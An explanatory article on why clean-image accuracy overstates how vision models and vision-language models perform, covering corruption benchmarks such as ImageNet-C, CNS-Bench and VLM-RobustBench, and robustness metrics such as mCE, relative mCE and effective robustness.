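# Why clean-image accuracy misleads: testing vision models under realistic noise, camera angle and lighting variation

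## What does accuracy on clean images measure?

A vision model is a computer program that has learned from example images to answer questions about new ones, such as which animal is in a photograph or whether a slide shows a tumour. Researchers usually judge such a model by its clean accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on the unaltered images of a benchmark (a fixed collection of images with known answers). Benchmark images tend to be sharp, well lit and well framed. Cameras in everyday use also produce blurred, dark, grainy and tilted pictures, and a model's accuracy on those can be far lower. Robustness testing measures how much accuracy drops and under which conditions.

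Photographs of groceries give an idea of the size of the gap. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, assembled 1,859 photos of household products by blind and low-vision photographers and had four AI models name each product, with its brand and variety. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 98.5% of the products in the 729 photos without quality problems. In the 1,130 photos with blur, bad framing, rotation or another flaw it identified 74.9%. Someone who had tested the model only on the good photos would have expected about 17 mistakes in the flawed ones; there were 284. The researchers had thrown out every photo in which they could not establish the product themselves, so the flawed pictures were still legible to a sighted person. (The two groups do show different products, and part of the difference may come from that.)

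All four were vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text together, such as a photo and a typed question, and answer in text. ChatGPT and Gemini run on VLMs, as do several apps that describe a blind user's surroundings. An image classifier is an older, simpler vision model that picks a label from a list its developers fixed in advance. Most ideas in robustness testing started with classifiers and are easiest to explain using them.

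### The held-out test

Suppose developers want a classifier that names the object in a photograph. They collect photographs, have people label each one, and split the collection in two. A learning algorithm uses the larger part, the training set. It runs an image through the model, compares the model's prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often many millions of them, so that the correct label would get a slightly higher score next time. It repeats this over the whole set many times. The developers then freeze the numbers and run the model on the other part, the test set, which played no role in training. The clean accuracy is the fraction of test images the model labels correctly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this procedure by its usual name, the holdout method. Developers hold images back because a large model can memorise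 its training set, and its accuracy on memorised images doesn't show how well it will do on new ones.

The best-known collection of this kind is ImageNet, a database of about 14.2 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. "ImageNet accuracy" usually refers to accuracy on a smaller selection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this selection, which has 1,000 categories, 120 of them dog breeds, with about 1.28 million training photos, 50,000 validation photos and 100,000 test photos. The organisers found candidate photos through Flickr and other search engines, paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object, and kept only those that a convincing majority confirmed. They then divided the newly collected photos at random between the validation and test sets. They keep the labels for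 the test photos secret, and most papers report accuracy on the validation photos, so "test set" in the ImageNet literature often means these 50,000.

Because of that vote, photos so dark or blurred that voters cannot agree on their content tend to drop out of the collection. The curators aimed for variety in size, pose and lighting, but Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, still count the filtering for agreement among the likely sources of bias in ImageNet.

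### What the score estimates

Statisticians describe the source of the images as a distribution, D: all the pairs of image and label that the collection process could have produced, each with its probability. Write f for the model, x for an image and y for its right label. The quantity of interest is then

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y ), for pairs (x, y) from D

or in words, the probability that the model is right about a fresh image from D. Nobody can observe the whole of D, so the share of correct answers on the test set stands in for it. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that essentially every empirical evaluation in machine learning depends on this substitution. As a matter of pure chance it is a safe one: with 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval around the measured accuracy is at most about one percentage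 point either way.

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score is a valid estimate if the test images had no influence on the model, were drawn independently from a single distribution, and are numerous enough. Large benchmarks easily have enough images. Their independence from the model is less certain, because researchers try many models on the same test set and keep the one that scores best, which makes its score somewhat too high.

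Recht and colleagues turn this into an equation. Take a model's error on an old test set and subtract its error on a new one. The difference is the sum of

- an adaptivity gap: error on the old test set, minus error on the old distribution as a whole;
- a distribution gap: error on the old distribution, minus error on the new distribution;
- a generalization gap: error on the new distribution, minus error on the new test set.

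Keeping the old test set secret shrinks the adaptivity gap, and collecting more new images shrinks the generalization gap, which is sampling error. Neither reduces the distribution gap. Adding a million clear photographs to a test set of clear photographs gives a more exact estimate of accuracy on clear photographs but doesn't measure accuracy in fog. However carefully it was measured, a clean score supports conclusions only about images from the same source, and conclusions about other images need separate evidence. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concedes to critics of benchmarks that there are many reasons why results transfer badly to the real world.

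Researchers score VLMs in much the same way, by asking a fixed set of questions about images and counting the right answers. But the idea of a "same source" is less clear for VLMs, because developers train them on enormous, often unpublished collections from the internet, and outsiders can seldom tell how close a benchmark is to the training images. A model may also be able to work out the answer from the wording of the question alone. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of VLMs on degraded images, therefore includes a run with the image removed.

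### Averaging over corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, start from the observation that developers judge most classifiers on images from D, while in a vast range of uses the classifiers have to work on poor ones. They propose a second number next to clean accuracy. A corruption, in their scheme, is a function c that turns a clean image x into a degraded image c(x): one such function adds grain, another adds fog. Let C be the set of corruptions under consideration, and w(c) the frequency with which corruption c occurs in the real world, with all the frequencies adding up to 1. Then

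corruption robustness = Σ w(c) · P( f(c(x)) = y ), summed over every c in C

Average accuracy under corruption is the model's accuracy on each type of corruption, weighted by how common that type is. For each type, one applies the corruption to every test image, keeps the label y unchanged, and records the accuracy. The correct label for a dog in fog is still "dog", so a drop in accuracy is the model's failure.

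w(c) is hard to estimate. How often a camera encounters fog depends on where it is installed, and a developer who has not kept records can only guess. ImageNet-C, the benchmark of artificially degraded photos that Hendrycks and Dietterich built on this definition, gives each corruption type the same weight in the final average instead of estimating w(c). This is convenient for comparing models, but the resulting figure does not predict accuracy in any particular place.

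### Corruption, natural shift and attack

In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) sort everyday image degradation by the stage at which it arises: the environment (rain, fog), the lens and sensor, the processing and compression software, or the transmission of the file. This degradation is unintended. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common corruptions as changes that affect an image's appearance but not its content, and that no one has designed to fool a neural network.

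In an adversarial attack someone has done exactly that. The attacker searches for a small change to the image, often too faint for a person to notice, that makes this particular model give a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the corresponding measure as

adversarial robustness = min P( f(x + δ) = y ), over all changes δ smaller than a budget b

Adversarial accuracy uses a minimum instead of an average. In practice, an attacker usually works out a separate δ for each image. Low adversarial accuracy shows what a capable opponent could do to the model, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will fail in drizzle, because drizzle isn't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which don't apply to weather. Adversarial robustness is a large field with its own methods,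 whereas testing under realistic noise, camera angle and lighting belongs with corruption and natural distribution shift.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) defines distribution shift as any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. A model that learned to recognise animals from one set of wildlife cameras faces such a shift when it has to work with new cameras. So does a model that learned chairs from eye-level photographs and is shown a chair from above, even if the photograph is sharp. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test images are unmodified and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Artificial fog is therefore a synthetic distribution shift.

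The term "distribution shift" has no settled definition. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, use the example of a car that reads street signs. They count snow in the town where the training images came from as a rare event within the original distribution. Driving the car to another country is a true shift, because the scenery, languages and signs are different. The distinction matters in theory, but a model trained without any images of snow has the same trouble with it under either definition. For the tests, it matters whether the correct answers stay the same. Signs with new meanings change the task, while snow, dusk and an odd camera angle change only how the same things look. Below, "distribution shift" refers only to such changes in appearance.

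### Two ways a clean score misleads

Koh and colleagues treat the images that a system meets as a mixture of domains, each with its own distribution and its own weight. An invented example in this form shows what follows for a single accuracy figure. A camera on a car supplies frames to a model. Of these frames 90% are clear, and the model is right on 95% of them; 8% come at dusk, with 85% accuracy; and 2% come in rain at night, with 50%. Overall accuracy is the weighted average:

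0.90 × 95% + 0.08 × 85% + 0.02 × 50% = 93.3%

| Condition | Share of frames | Accuracy | Errors per 10,000 frames | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 95% | 450 | 67% |
| Dusk | 8% | 85% | 120 | 18% |
| Night rain | 2% | 50% | 100 | 15% |
| All frames | 100% | 93.3% | 670 | 100% |

This model would score 95% on a benchmark of clear frames, which overstates its average accuracy in use by 1.7 points. It would make 670 mistakes in every 10,000 frames, about a third more than the 500 implied by the clean score. The size of the overstatement depends as much on how often each condition occurs as on the model. In a city where 60% of frames are clear, 30% fall at dusk and 10% in night rain, the same model's accuracy would be 87.5%. Corruption robustness excludes clear frames by definition, and on the remaining frames, in their original proportions, the model's accuracy is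 78%.

Testing on a random sample of everything the camera records would correct this and give an accurate average of about 93.3%. That average still wouldn't show where the errors are concentrated. Night rain accounts for 2% of the frames and about 15% of the errors, and a passenger out in it is relying on a model that is wrong on half the frames. Those errors also occur together, during the same half hour on the same wet road, whereas a reader who sees only "93.3%" might imagine occasional errors spread evenly over the year.

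Choosing between models by average accuracy can even favor one that does worse in rare conditions. Suppose a second model scores 96% on clear frames, the same 85% at dusk, and 10% in night rain. Its overall accuracy is 93.4%, so it beats the first model on both the clean test and the overall average, even though it usually fails in night rain. Drenkow and colleagues note that a model can reach a high expected score without coping with conditions that are rare but important, and *VLM-RobustBench* reports the fall in accuracy for each condition because a mean can hide such failures. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although missing a pedestrian at night is more serious than misreading a billboard at noon.

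Scoring each condition separately solves this problem, but it requires enough images of each. A random sample of 1,000 frames from this car would contain around 20 from night rain. If the model got 10 of those right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in night rain would run from about 27% to 73%, which is too wide to be much use. To get a more precise estimate, testers have to deliberately collect images of rare conditions or simulate those conditions using the clear images they already have.

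## How do tests with artificial noise, blur and weather work?

Simulating bad conditions is usually easier than waiting for them. A perturbation suite is a fixed set of image changes, usually at several strengths, that testers apply to one test set. The degraded pictures keep their original labels, and testers can compare each one with its clean original. Many suites follow ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019.

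### The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C consists of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photos, altered in 15 ways at five severities each, for a total of 3.75 million images. The table lists the 15 types of alteration in their four groups. Its last column gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015, averaged over the five severities. These averages were calculated from the error rates that Hendrycks and Dietterich list. ResNet-50 classifies 76% of the clean photos correctly.

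| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Grain in low light | 29% |
| | Shot noise | Random arrival of light particles | 27% |
| | Impulse noise | Stray coloured pixels from bit errors | 23% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | A lens out of focus | 39% |
| | Glass blur | A frosted window or panel | 26% |
| | Motion blur | A camera moving quickly | 39% |
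| | Zoom blur | A camera rushing towards the object | 36% |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow in front of the object | 32% |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window | 38% |
| | Fog | Fog around the object | 46% |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight | 68% |
| Digital | Contrast | Lighting and the object's own colour | 39% |
| | Elastic | Stretching of small image regions | 45% |
| | Pixelation | Enlarging a low-resolution image | 45% |
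| | JPEG | Heavy file compression | 53% |

Real fog varies, so the program randomizes the effects where it can and gives each photo its own fog pattern. The five severities range, in the researchers' words, from "negligible to pulverizing".

### Making one corruption

Gaussian noise is among the simplest corruptions to produce. An image file stores every pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The program divides each number by 255 to get a value x between 0 and 1, adds a random amount ε, and cuts off anything that falls outside the range:

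x′ = clip( x + ε, 0, 1 ), with ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

To add noise, a program divides each pixel value by 255, adds a random number whose typical size is set by σ, multiplies the result by 255 and saves the picture. The strongest setting in *VLM-RobustBench* is σ = 0.10. A pixel value of 120 is first scaled to 0.47. If the random number is +0.13, the result is 0.60, which is saved as 153. A neighbouring pixel that also started at 120 might get −0.06 and be saved as 105, so a smooth grey wall turns grainy. Adding 0.13 to a bright pixel of value 240 would push it above 1, so the program stores it as 255. Raising the severity requires changing only σ.

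Shot noise is closer to what happens in a camera. Light arrives in separate particles, and a sensor that expects ten of them in a given instant may catch seven or thirteen. The formula is

x′ = clip( k / λ, 0, 1 ), with k from a Poisson distribution with mean λx

where λ is the average number of particles that a fully white pixel receives. A small λ corresponds to a dark scene or a short exposure. The typical error in a pixel is √(x/λ), so for a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5) it is 0.14 at λ = 25 and 0.32 at λ = 5. Other types of noise differ in small ways. In the copy of the ImageNet-C code that the software library YAMLE contains, speckle noise is x + xε, which puts more noise on bright areas than on dark ones.

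Because the draws are random, two people who run the same code get slightly different pictures. The benchmark's documentation, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, therefore strongly recommends using the stored image files over generating new ones. The stored files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every noisy image in ImageNet-C also has a little compression damage.

### The rule against training on the corruptions

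Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train models on the 15 corruptions, because the suite is meant to show how a model performs in bad conditions it wasn't trained on. They cite earlier work in which a classifier trained on one kind of blur did not become good at handling other kinds. A model trained on the benchmark's fog could score well and still fail in a sandstorm. They allow other distortions in training, along with the usual cropping and mirroring, and ask anyone who does train on the 15 to say so.

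Four further types are for tuning a model during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. The instructions for *imagecorruptions imaug*, a PyPI package that generates the same corruptions, recommend that anyone who trains on the 15 test on these four.

### Small changes in sequence

A second suite from the same paper, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answer stays the same when the image barely changes. It turns each validation photo into short sequences of frames, one for each of ten kinds of change. In a translation sequence, the picture shifts sideways by one pixel per frame. Other sequences rotate, tilt, rescale or brighten the picture, or add snow or blur, changing it slightly from one frame to the next. In the two noise sequences, each frame is instead the clean photo with new, faint noise added, because noise that built up from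 frame to frame would soon ruin the picture.

ImageNet-P measures how often a model's top answer changes from one frame to the next. When the picture slowly changed size, ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, changed its answer between 15.6% of pairs of neighbouring frames, although two such frames look nearly identical to a person. ImageNet-P doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that gave every frame the same label would get a perfect score.

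### The results of 2019

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared classifiers ranging from AlexNet (2012), which started the boom in neural networks for vision, to ResNet-50. AlexNet's accuracy fell 35 points, from 56.5% on clean photos to about 21% on ImageNet-C. ResNet-50's fell 37 points, from 76.1% to about 39%. The researchers concluded that the gains on corrupted images came mostly from higher overall accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed. ResNet-50 was still the better choice for degraded photos, since it classified nearly twice as many of them correctly.

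### Depth, new corruptions and object detection

ImageNet-C's fog is a cloudy texture that a program lays over a flat picture. In real fog a nearby car stays clear while the houses behind it vanish. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) imitates this with a depth map, which gives the distance d from the camera to each point in the picture. The share of light that gets through the fog is

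t = exp( −βd )

where β sets the thickness of the fog, and the fog's own colour makes up the rest of the pixel. With β = 0.05 per metre, 61% of the light from an object 10 metres away reaches the camera, but only 8% from an object at 50 metres.

Depth information also makes blur more realistic. For defocus, the program divides the scene into layers by distance and calculates each layer's blur from camera geometry. For motion blur, it turns the photo into a cloud of points in space, moves a virtual camera through it and merges the views, so nearby objects smear more than distant ones. The suite has 20 corruptions, including changes in lighting and viewpoint. Most require depth information for every photo, and some need a full 3D model of the scene, so the suite is harder to apply to an arbitrary image collection than ImageNet-C.

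Another suite tests whether researchers had unintentionally tuned their methods to ImageNet-C. Many methods train a model on altered copies of its training images, which is called augmentation. On the Ecosyste.ms leaderboard, one such method lowers ResNet-50's mean corruption error, a score relative to AlexNet's errors, from 76.7% to 53.6%. But if the altered copies resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, the model has in effect trained for the test without breaking the rule.

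*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) checks for this with ImageNet-C-bar. The researchers made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C's. They also matched the difficulty, so that a model with ordinary training makes about as many errors on the new set as on the old one. Every augmentation method they tested did worse on the new set. Since the new set was no harder for an ordinary model, part of the methods' success on ImageNet-C must have been specific to its corruptions. (Models that train on billions of web images may have met many of these corruptions already, which is a separate complication.)

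The same kind of test works for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it. Noise and fog don't move the objects, so the original boxes still fit. Elastic stretching shifts objects slightly, so the boxes fit less exactly. The main obstacle was image size, because the functions in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* take images of 224 by 224 pixels, and street scenes are larger and wider. OpenTrain, an index of research code, lists a package for corrupting images of any size alongside a 2019 benchmark of object detection for autonomous driving.

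### Snow that can be turned up gradually

Severity varies continuously, so in *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) replace the five fixed levels with a continuous scale. They use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, and train a small set of extra weights for each combination of object and condition, such as "dog" and "heavy snow". They multiply these weights by a number s and add them to the generator, so that raising s strengthens the condition. At s = 0 the dog stands on a lawn, and as s rises, snow covers the lawn and then the dog. The extra weights stay switched off during the first quarter of generation, when the layout of the picture takes shape, so the dog itself stays roughly the same as s changes.

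The suite covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 conditions. Six are kinds of weather or bad air (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are artistic styles such as cartoon or painting. For each picture one can find the failure point:

failure point = the smallest s at which f( X(s) ) ≠ c

where X(s) is the picture at strength s and c the right class. In snow, failures accumulate gradually as s rises. With the cartoon style, most of them come at around s = 1.5.

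Rankings of models also depend on s. On the painting style, a standard vision transformer (a type of network that processes an image as a grid of patches) beat the other models at low strength but did worse than them at high strength. A single average or a test at one severity would hide this. The generator also causes problems, as Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge. When it adds snow, it also adds whatever it learned to associate with snow, and a model may fail because of those additions.

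### VLM-RobustBench

Researchers now routinely apply ImageNet-C's methods to VLMs. For instance, in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026) test a new training method by adding noise, blur, weather and digital damage to images from existing benchmarks. The broadest such suite covered here is *VLM-RobustBench*. Its first version covers 11 open-weight models from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3), but its main results average only nine of them, leaving out two that reason at length before they answer. A later version, for the ICML conference, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same main drops in accuracy.

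The suite has 49 image alterations. Forty-two come in low, mid and high severity, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, which gives 42 × 3 + 7 = 133 settings. The models answer the same multiple-choice questions at each setting. Of these, 869 are from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture, and 532 are from MMMU-Pro, which are more like university exam questions. On clean images, the nine models get 85% to 91% right on MMBench and 31% to 42% on MMMU-Pro. Seeing the picture adds about 47 points on MMBench but only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so MMBench is better for measuring the effect of a bad picture.

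Depending on the model, between 64% and 90% of the paper's low-severity settings lowered accuracy by one point or less. The high setting for darkening, which cut the picture to a tenth of its brightness, lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Glass blur at the low setting lowered it by 8.1 points, and enlarging the picture sixfold ("upsampling") lowered it by between 26 and 34, depending on the model. The figures for darkening are not entirely consistent, because the paper also gives an average loss of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models, yet reports that only about 3% of their answers went from right to wrong. The table shows the average loss in points for two of the model families.

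| Alteration | Setting at low, mid, high | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 1.5×, 3×, 6× | 2.3, 13.1, 28.7 | 3.8, 17.6, 30.6 |
| Elastic stretching | 30, 80, 180 | 0.8, 6.0, 25.3 | 0.8, 7.9, 26.3 |
| Glass blur | σ = 0.5, 0.9, 1.3 | 7.0, 5.6, 4.1 | 9.8, 8.3, 7.1 |
| Shot noise | λ = 25, 10, 5 | 0.6, 2.2, 5.1 | 3.3, 6.0, 12.4 |
| JPEG compression | quality 80, 50, 20 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 |

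The researchers conclude that how bad a picture looks to a person only weakly predicts how hard it is for a model, and that current VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile", meaning that they tolerate changes in colour and light but not changes that move pixels around. Both conclusions depend on the assumptions that the right answer is still right after the alteration and that "low" really is milder than "high".

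### Does the right answer survive?

The first assumption, that altering an image leaves the correct answer unchanged, is usually safe for ImageNet. A mirrored photo of a dog still shows a dog, and mirroring is a standard part of training. But a VLM may have to say whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate, and mirroring the picture reverses the answer. Inverting the colours turns a red car cyan. *VLM-RobustBench* keeps the original answer key, so in these cases it marks a model wrong for describing the altered picture correctly. On MMBench, a vertical flip lowered scores by 10.3 points, colour inversion by 10.1 and a horizontal flip by 6.9. The researchers class the vertical flip and colour inversion results as catastrophic failures.

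The answer key marks correct colour names wrong after inversion, but this probably explains only a few of the 10.1 points lost. Another alteration, which swaps the picture's red, green and blue values, disrupts colour questions just as much and lowered the score by only 3.2 points. Inversion also makes light things dark, so faces look like photographic negatives. The flips change answers about position and also make any writing in the picture harder to read, and the results include no comparison that would separate these two effects.

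Cropping can remove the information needed to answer a question. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) test VLMs on chemistry and mathematics questions with blur, low contrast, rotation and cropping. In one series, they crop more and more of the image from one side, which they describe as removing evidence. If the missing strip contained an essential chemical symbol, a wrong answer doesn't show that the model is poor at visual perception.

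The upsampling test in *VLM-RobustBench* may also crop the image. Enlarging a picture sixfold lowered scores by around 31 points on average, while shrinking it to 15% of its width and height lowered them by only 5 to 10, depending on the model family. This is surprising because enlarging alone discards nothing, while shrinking to that size discards about 98% of the pixels. The researchers suspect that enlargement disturbs the small square patches into which these models divide an image. Another possibility is that the program enlarges the picture and then crops it to its original size. The model would then see 44% of the scene at the low setting, 11% at mid and 3% at high, and many questions would be impossible for anyone to answer. The paper's list of settings gives only the scale factor, which fits either explanation.

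This affects the finding that models are fragile to spatial changes. On MMBench, there were 58 losses of more than ten points, counting each model at each setting separately. Upsampling accounts for 18 of them, and the on/off alterations, mainly the vertical flip and inversion, account for another nine. Nearly half of these losses therefore come from alterations that may have changed or removed the right answer. Elastic stretching still supports the finding, because all nine models lost 23 to 29 points at the high setting.

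Dünkel and colleagues faced the same problem, because an image generator set to add heavy snow may produce a picture with no dog in it. They had people label a sample of pictures and built an automatic filter, which removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object and, by mistake, 12% of the good ones. An older type of filter caught 90% of the bad pictures but also discarded 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it discarded tended to be difficult, which made the drop in accuracy seem too small, while using no filter made the drop seem too large. Even a perfect filter would leave some ambiguous cases. For example, "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class, so a classifier that gives this label to a cartoon of a dog is arguably correct.

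For a few hundred questions, the simplest check is to show people only the altered pictures and drop every question they can no longer answer correctly. For flipped pictures, one can also correct the answer key by swapping "left" and "right".

### Is "high" really worse than "low"?

In *VLM-RobustBench*, glass blur reduced accuracy more at the low setting than at the high one in all four model families, which is too regular to be chance. The researchers take this as further evidence that different things are difficult for models and for people.

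The settings suggest another explanation. Glass blur smooths the image, randomly swaps neighbouring pixels, and smooths it again. In the ImageNet-C code, as copied in YAMLE, it has three settings: the width σ of the smoothing, the maximum swap distance, and the number of rounds of swapping. In the version for 64-pixel images, for example, both the swap distance and σ increase between severity 1 and severity 5, with the swap distance doubling. The list in *VLM-RobustBench* gives only σ, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the swapping stays the same, a higher "severity" just means more smoothing over the same scrambled pixels, which may well make the picture easier to recognise. Varying the swap distance while keeping σ fixed would show whether this explanation is right. Either way, an 8-point drop from slightly scrambled pixels is a real weakness, as long as people can still answer the questions.

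*VLM-RobustBench* also counts how often the loss is larger at low severity than at mid, or larger at mid than at high. This happened in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, but much of that could be chance. An alteration with no effect would give three small random differences, and only one of their six possible orders is ascending, so it would be counted about five times in six. With 532 questions, one answer changes the score by 0.19 points, and a different 532 questions would put many of these small differences in another order. The researchers argue that sampling plays no part because each alteration gives the same picture every time, but this only makes the result repeatable on the same questions.

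Comparing the severity of two different corruptions is harder still. In the same suite, the strongest Gaussian noise has σ = 0.10. The weakest shot noise has λ = 25, which by the formula above gives a mid-grey pixel a typical error of 0.14, so at that brightness the "low" shot noise is grainier than the "high" Gaussian noise. Likewise, the contrast between harmless darkening and harmful glass blur depends partly on the settings the designers chose for each. One way to put corruptions on a common scale is to match them by the errors of a reference model, as ImageNet-C-bar does. To support a claim about how bad a picture looks to people, testers would also need to measure that, for example by having people answer the questions at every setting and ranking the settings by how many mistakes they make.

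## How is a fall in accuracy turned into a robustness score?

ImageNet-C produces 75 accuracy figures for every model, one for each corruption at each severity, and *VLM-RobustBench* produces 133. To compare models, researchers condense these figures into one or two numbers. There are many formulas for doing this, and different formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing its formula.

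### Drop and relative drop

The simplest measure is the drop in percentage points:

drop = clean accuracy − accuracy under the corruption

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 50% has a drop of 40 points, which means 40 more mistakes in every 100 pictures. The drop is easy to understand, but it leaves out how accurate the model was to begin with. A model that guesses at random has a drop of about zero because its accuracy was already at chance level.

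The relative drop takes the starting level into account:

relative drop = drop / clean accuracy

For the same model, the relative drop is 40/90, or 44%. The formula treats 0% as the lowest possible score, which is wrong for multiple-choice tests. With ten options, guessing gives 10%. A model that falls from 30% to 10% has lost all its advantage over guessing, yet its relative drop is only 67%.

### Corruption error and mCE

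ImageNet-C mixes harsh corruptions with mild ones. AlexNet, the classifier from 2012, gets 92.3% of the pictures with impulse noise wrong but only 56.5% of those with changed brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors on each corruption by AlexNet's. If E(c, s) is the error rate on corruption c at severity s, then

CE(c) = Σ E(c, s) for the model / Σ E(c, s) for AlexNet, each summed over s = 1 to 5

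This is the corruption error, CE(c). The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruption types, usually written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, so on average it makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate changes how much each corruption counts. Cutting a model's error rate on brightness by five points lowers that CE by 8.8, while the same improvement on impulse noise lowers its CE by only 5.4. A model gains more from improving on corruptions where AlexNet's error rate was lower. If AlexNet had got every picture wrong, mCE would equal the plain average error rate.

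An mCE also depends on which AlexNet figures the researchers used. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), a paper on a training method, mentions that research groups have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways. It takes its AlexNet figures from an earlier paper and reports the plain average error alongside the mCE, so readers can at least compare models without relying on AlexNet as a reference.

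mCE scores are not comparable when they use different reference models. *VLM-RobustBench* uses the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each benchmark as its reference, such as Gemma-3-12B on MMBench. The best model on MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B, has an mCE of 62.9. This is lower than ResNet-50's 76.7, but it doesn't show that Qwen3-VL-30B is more robust, because the two figures come from different tasks, corruptions and reference models.

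The mCE of 62.9 also contains little information about corruption, because it nearly matches the ratio of the two models' clean error rates. On clean MMBench images, Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3% of the questions wrong and Gemma-3-12B gets 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 63.3%. On MMMU-Pro, the best mCE is 85.0, for InternVL3.5-14B, and the corresponding ratio of clean errors is 84.3%. Most of the corruptions in this suite are mild enough that a model's errors on altered images are largely the ones it also makes on clean images.

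### Relative mCE

To separate the damage from the errors a model makes anyway, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error first:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] for the model / Σ [E(c, s) − E(clean)] for AlexNet

The relative mCE is the average of this over the 15 types. ResNet-50 scores 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, because its error rate rises a little more under corruption. Its mCE is still much better than AlexNet's because its error rate starts much lower.

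Subtracting the clean error rate can make the denominator small, which exaggerates differences between networks. JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error rate by only 17 points. It raises SqueezeNet's by 39 points, which gives this small network a relative CE of 229, though its clean accuracy is about the same as AlexNet's. SqueezeNet's relative mCE over all 15 types is 118, and without JPEG it would be about 110.

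### An example in which the measures disagree

Take a reference model and two candidates, A and B, and test all three on a single corruption.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Error under corruption | 80% | 50% | 52% |
| Drop | 40 points | 40 points | 32 points |
| Relative drop | 67% | 44% | 40% |
| Corruption error | 100 | 62.5 | 65 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 100 | 80 |

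Corruption error favours A, while relative corruption error, the drop and the relative drop all favour B.

A is the better model to install because it makes fewer mistakes on both clean and corrupted pictures, and therefore on any mixture of the two. B's smaller drop in accuracy does not make up for its additional mistakes.

Relative corruption error is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new design or training method limits the damage from corruption. B's design or training method may be worth using in a more accurate model. But the measure also improves when a model gets worse on clean images. If B's clean error rose from 20% to 30% and its corrupted error stayed at 52%, its relative corruption error would fall from 80 to 55.

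### Effective robustness

Whether a drop is large or small for a model of a given accuracy depends on what other models do. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate after the shift, but given its clean accuracy one might have expected better. They define

effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − β(clean accuracy)

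where β(x) is the accuracy under the shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with clean accuracy x. To find β, they plot many models that had no special robustness training, with clean accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other, and fit a line. They first convert each accuracy a to its logit, ln( a / (1 − a) ). This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point matters more: going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors.

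Suppose the fitted line were

logit(shifted accuracy) = logit(clean accuracy) − 0.8

An ordinary model with 80% clean accuracy would then score about 64% under the shift, and one with 90% would score about 80%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% would have an effective robustness of +11 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% would have −4 points.

A score of zero means that a model is typical, but a typical model may still cope badly. On this invented line, one with 80% clean accuracy loses 16 points. The score also depends on which models the researchers used to fit the line, and a developer with only one model can't calculate it without results from many others.

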